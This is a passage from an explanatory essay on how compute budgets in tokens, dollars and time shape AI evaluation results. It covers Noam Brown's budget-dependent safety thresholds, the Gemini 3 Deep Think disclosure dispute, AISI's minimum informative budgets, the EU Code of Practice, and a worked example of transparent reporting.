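Setting a cap in tokens makes it easier for others to repeat, because price changes don't affect it. But token counts are a poor way to compare models, because tokenizers and prices differ. They also leave out an agent's other costs, which can be most of the total. In the NanoGPT runs, GPU experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

A budget in dollars covers all of these costs and can be compared with human wages, which is why METR prefers it for the expenditure horizon. But dollar figures go out of date. If a provider lowers its price for cached text, the same budget buys a longer run. Time matters if the work has a deadline, or if the test compares agents with people working for a fixed number of hours. But how much an agent can do in an hour depends on the provider's speed, and an evaluator who runs many agents in parallel can spend a lot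 of money in that hour.

A good solution is to set the cap in tokens and publish the average use of fresh input, cached input and output, together with other costs, prices and the date. Readers can then recalculate the bill when prices change. They can't work out from a total in dollars how many tokens of each kind an agent used.

### Brown's case for thresholds with a budget

In his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposes that evaluators report how performance changes with the amount of computation used, instead of a single score. Brown, who used GPT-5.5 to argue that benchmarks had concealed progress, also wants developers to revise their preparedness frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities that would require stronger safeguards.

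A threshold such as "can carry out a serious cyberattack" is incomplete if a model can do it for $10,000 but not for $100. According to Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), safety evaluations typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. In AISI's hacking tests, no run capped at 50 million tokens cost more than $60, which is consistent with Brown's figure for evaluations. A threshold could instead specify what a model must not be able to do for, say, $1,000 with a good scaffold.

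An expensive test can also give early warning, because the same ability will be cheaper later. Brown says that what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Gundlach and colleagues measured a slower decline, with the cost of reaching a fixed score falling five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold drop like Brown's would take four to six years. Even the slower decline matters for a threshold set in dollars. An attack that costs $5,000 to run with a given model today is above a $1,000 limit, but could fall below it within a year without any change to the model.

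Testing at such budgets quickly becomes unaffordable. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 separate hacking challenges would cost $355,000 per model at $1,000 an attempt, and $3.55 billion at $10 million an attempt. Time also limits testing because, as Brown points out, the only sure way to learn what a model does after working for a month is to run it for a month.

Brown therefore proposes projecting results at large budgets from cheaper runs. This is reasonable over a short range of budgets but risky over a long one. If a model scores 40% at $1, 50% at $10 and 60% at $100, adding 10 points for each tenfold increase in budget gives an impossible 110% at $10 million. A curve that flattens near 100% avoids this, but the forecast depends on the curve's assumed shape. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that cheap runs couldn't reliably show which new tasks a model would solve, and a safety threshold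 may concern just one such task.

An evaluator can run most of the test on small budgets and save large ones for the tasks that matter most in judging whether a model has reached a threshold. The large-budget runs should include some tasks on which the model has made no visible progress, since it may succeed only after many millions of tokens.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google DeepMind released an upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no safety results with the release. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, objected that companies would have little reason to disclose risks if those that disclosed nothing escaped criticism.

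*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the responses. Google, after correcting an earlier statement, said that its safety framework didn't require new tests for this upgrade but that it had run some and would publish them. Brown thought the criticism missed the larger problem. Anyone could build a scaffold that used even more computation than Deep Think, so Google should already have measured what the underlying model could do with a large budget. If developers did this routinely, releasing Deep Think would probably change little beyond making a good scaffold easier to use.

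Mowshowitz's reply accepts part of this. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one before releasing it. If Google's scaffold was better, it needed separate tests. He also argues that much of the difficulty of using a large budget is working out how to spend it. A malicious user with $1,000 but no scaffold can do less than one who can spend the same amount on a finished product. This is a good objection to treating a released product as harmless merely because an expert could have built it.

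The dispute also rested on a mistake about which model Deep Think used. It ran on the new Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think. The new model alone therefore accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think. Brown's general argument doesn't depend on this case, but the case is poor evidence that more computation alone can produce such a jump.

Google's later results partly support both sides. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports tests in Deep Think mode for most kinds of risk, and the model stayed below the levels that would require stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, Google tested the model with and without Deep Think. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think once Google took cost into account, and showed no greater ability even at "high levels of inference". Brown asked for this kind of comparison, but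 the card gives neither the budgets nor the scores, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the comparison was.

### Cost reporting in practice

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, plots scores against cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and counts a task as wrong if the model didn't produce an answer. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists costs, and one entry, Tycho, solved all of the public ARC-AGI-3 demonstration games for $2,986. ARC Prize explains that entries to a separate competition had a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

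These costs let a reader distinguish an efficient system from an expensive one with the same score. The $10,000 limit is sensible for a contest about efficiency, but it removes the part of the curve that Brown considers most important for safety. The ARC-AGI-3 runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each cost over $20,000, so the chart would omit them if the limit applies to that benchmark too.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a low score is evidence of low ability. It checks whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. Suppose a model solves 30 tasks at least once with 1 million tokens each, 38 with 2 million, 41 with 4 million and still 41 with 8 million. Four million would seem to be enough, but the model might still solve more tasks with a budget above 8 million. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack with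 less than 30 million tokens. The minimum may also be too low for newer models.

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large budgets for the hardest tasks. It reports how consistently the models succeed and how difficult the tasks are. It is also working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at small ones, but lists this as an open question.

### A shared format for results

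Other researchers can use a result more easily if it comes with its settings. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for evaluation results. Developers and outside testers can contribute, and converters can import logs from common testing programs, including HELM and Inspect AI. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's page with a link to its full record.

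The EvalEval Coalition asks testers to document the temperature, the maximum number of tokens and the testing program. For agents, it also asks for the evaluation plan and limits. A converter can't supply a limit that the original log left out. *Evaluation Cards*, a related project, analysed 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in reporting. It adds signals to each record showing whether others could reproduce the result and compare it with other scores.

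Using every expensive result twice would at best halve the cost, while the question-selection methods described earlier can shrink an agent benchmark two- or threefold and some older benchmarks a hundredfold. Hugging Face's argument that such reuse would save more money than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined therefore seems too optimistic. But reuse keeps every task, and testers can combine it with a smaller question set.

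### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. These obligations began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, which the Code calls models with systemic risk. For their full risk assessments, developers who sign the Code agree to:

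- **Method:** use state-of-the-art techniques to bring out a model's abilities, for example by adapting test-time compute, and match both the expected use of the model and what relevant malicious users could get out of it.
- **Computation:** give evaluation teams enough for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- **Time:** give them enough to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
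- **Outside evaluators:** give them adequate access, time and resources as well. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar in safety to one it has already assessed, or if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search.

The Code doesn't specify how many tokens or dollars are enough, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree. Its requirement to match malicious users is close to Brown's proposal, but it may refer mainly to their skills and methods rather than their money. A month-long run would also use up the 20 business days before anyone could analyse the results, although that period is a minimum.

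Developers can meet such a standard in different ways, as their reports show. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed. Its examples of adapting test-time compute include flexible token limits in cyber tests and counting the best of five attempts in tests on biological and other weapons. These measures may be adequate, but an outsider cannot learn from either description how large the budget was.

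### What a small budget can still show

A tester with a few hundred dollars can report the exact limits, the share of runs that reached them and the results of a small check at a higher budget. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once each. Each run is capped at 500,000 tokens, which cost at most $1, so the main test costs at most $200. The agent solves 80 tasks, or 40%, and 50 runs end at the cap without a solution.

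The tester then draws 15 of the 50 cut-off runs at random and repeats them with 2 million tokens, for at most $4 each. If three succeed, the model would solve about 20% of the cut-off tasks at the higher cap, raising the score by 5 points to about 45%. Because the sample is small, the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. Some runs might also succeed by chance on a second attempt, so the tester should repeat the same 15 tasks at the original cap. The two checks together cost at most $75, compared with up to $800 for running the full test at the higher cap.

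If none of the repeats at the original cap succeed, the published result could read:

> The agent solved 40% of 200 tasks (standard error 3.5 points), with one attempt per task and at most 500,000 tokens per attempt, including cached input. Its context was not compacted, and it was not told its budget. A quarter of the runs reached the cap. Of 15 tasks chosen at random from those cut off, 3 succeeded when rerun with 2 million tokens and none succeeded when rerun with 500,000.

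The tester should also report the model version, scaffold, effort setting, output cap and prices. When comparing several models, the tester should give each model's share of cut-off runs and repeat some of those runs for every model that often reaches the cap.
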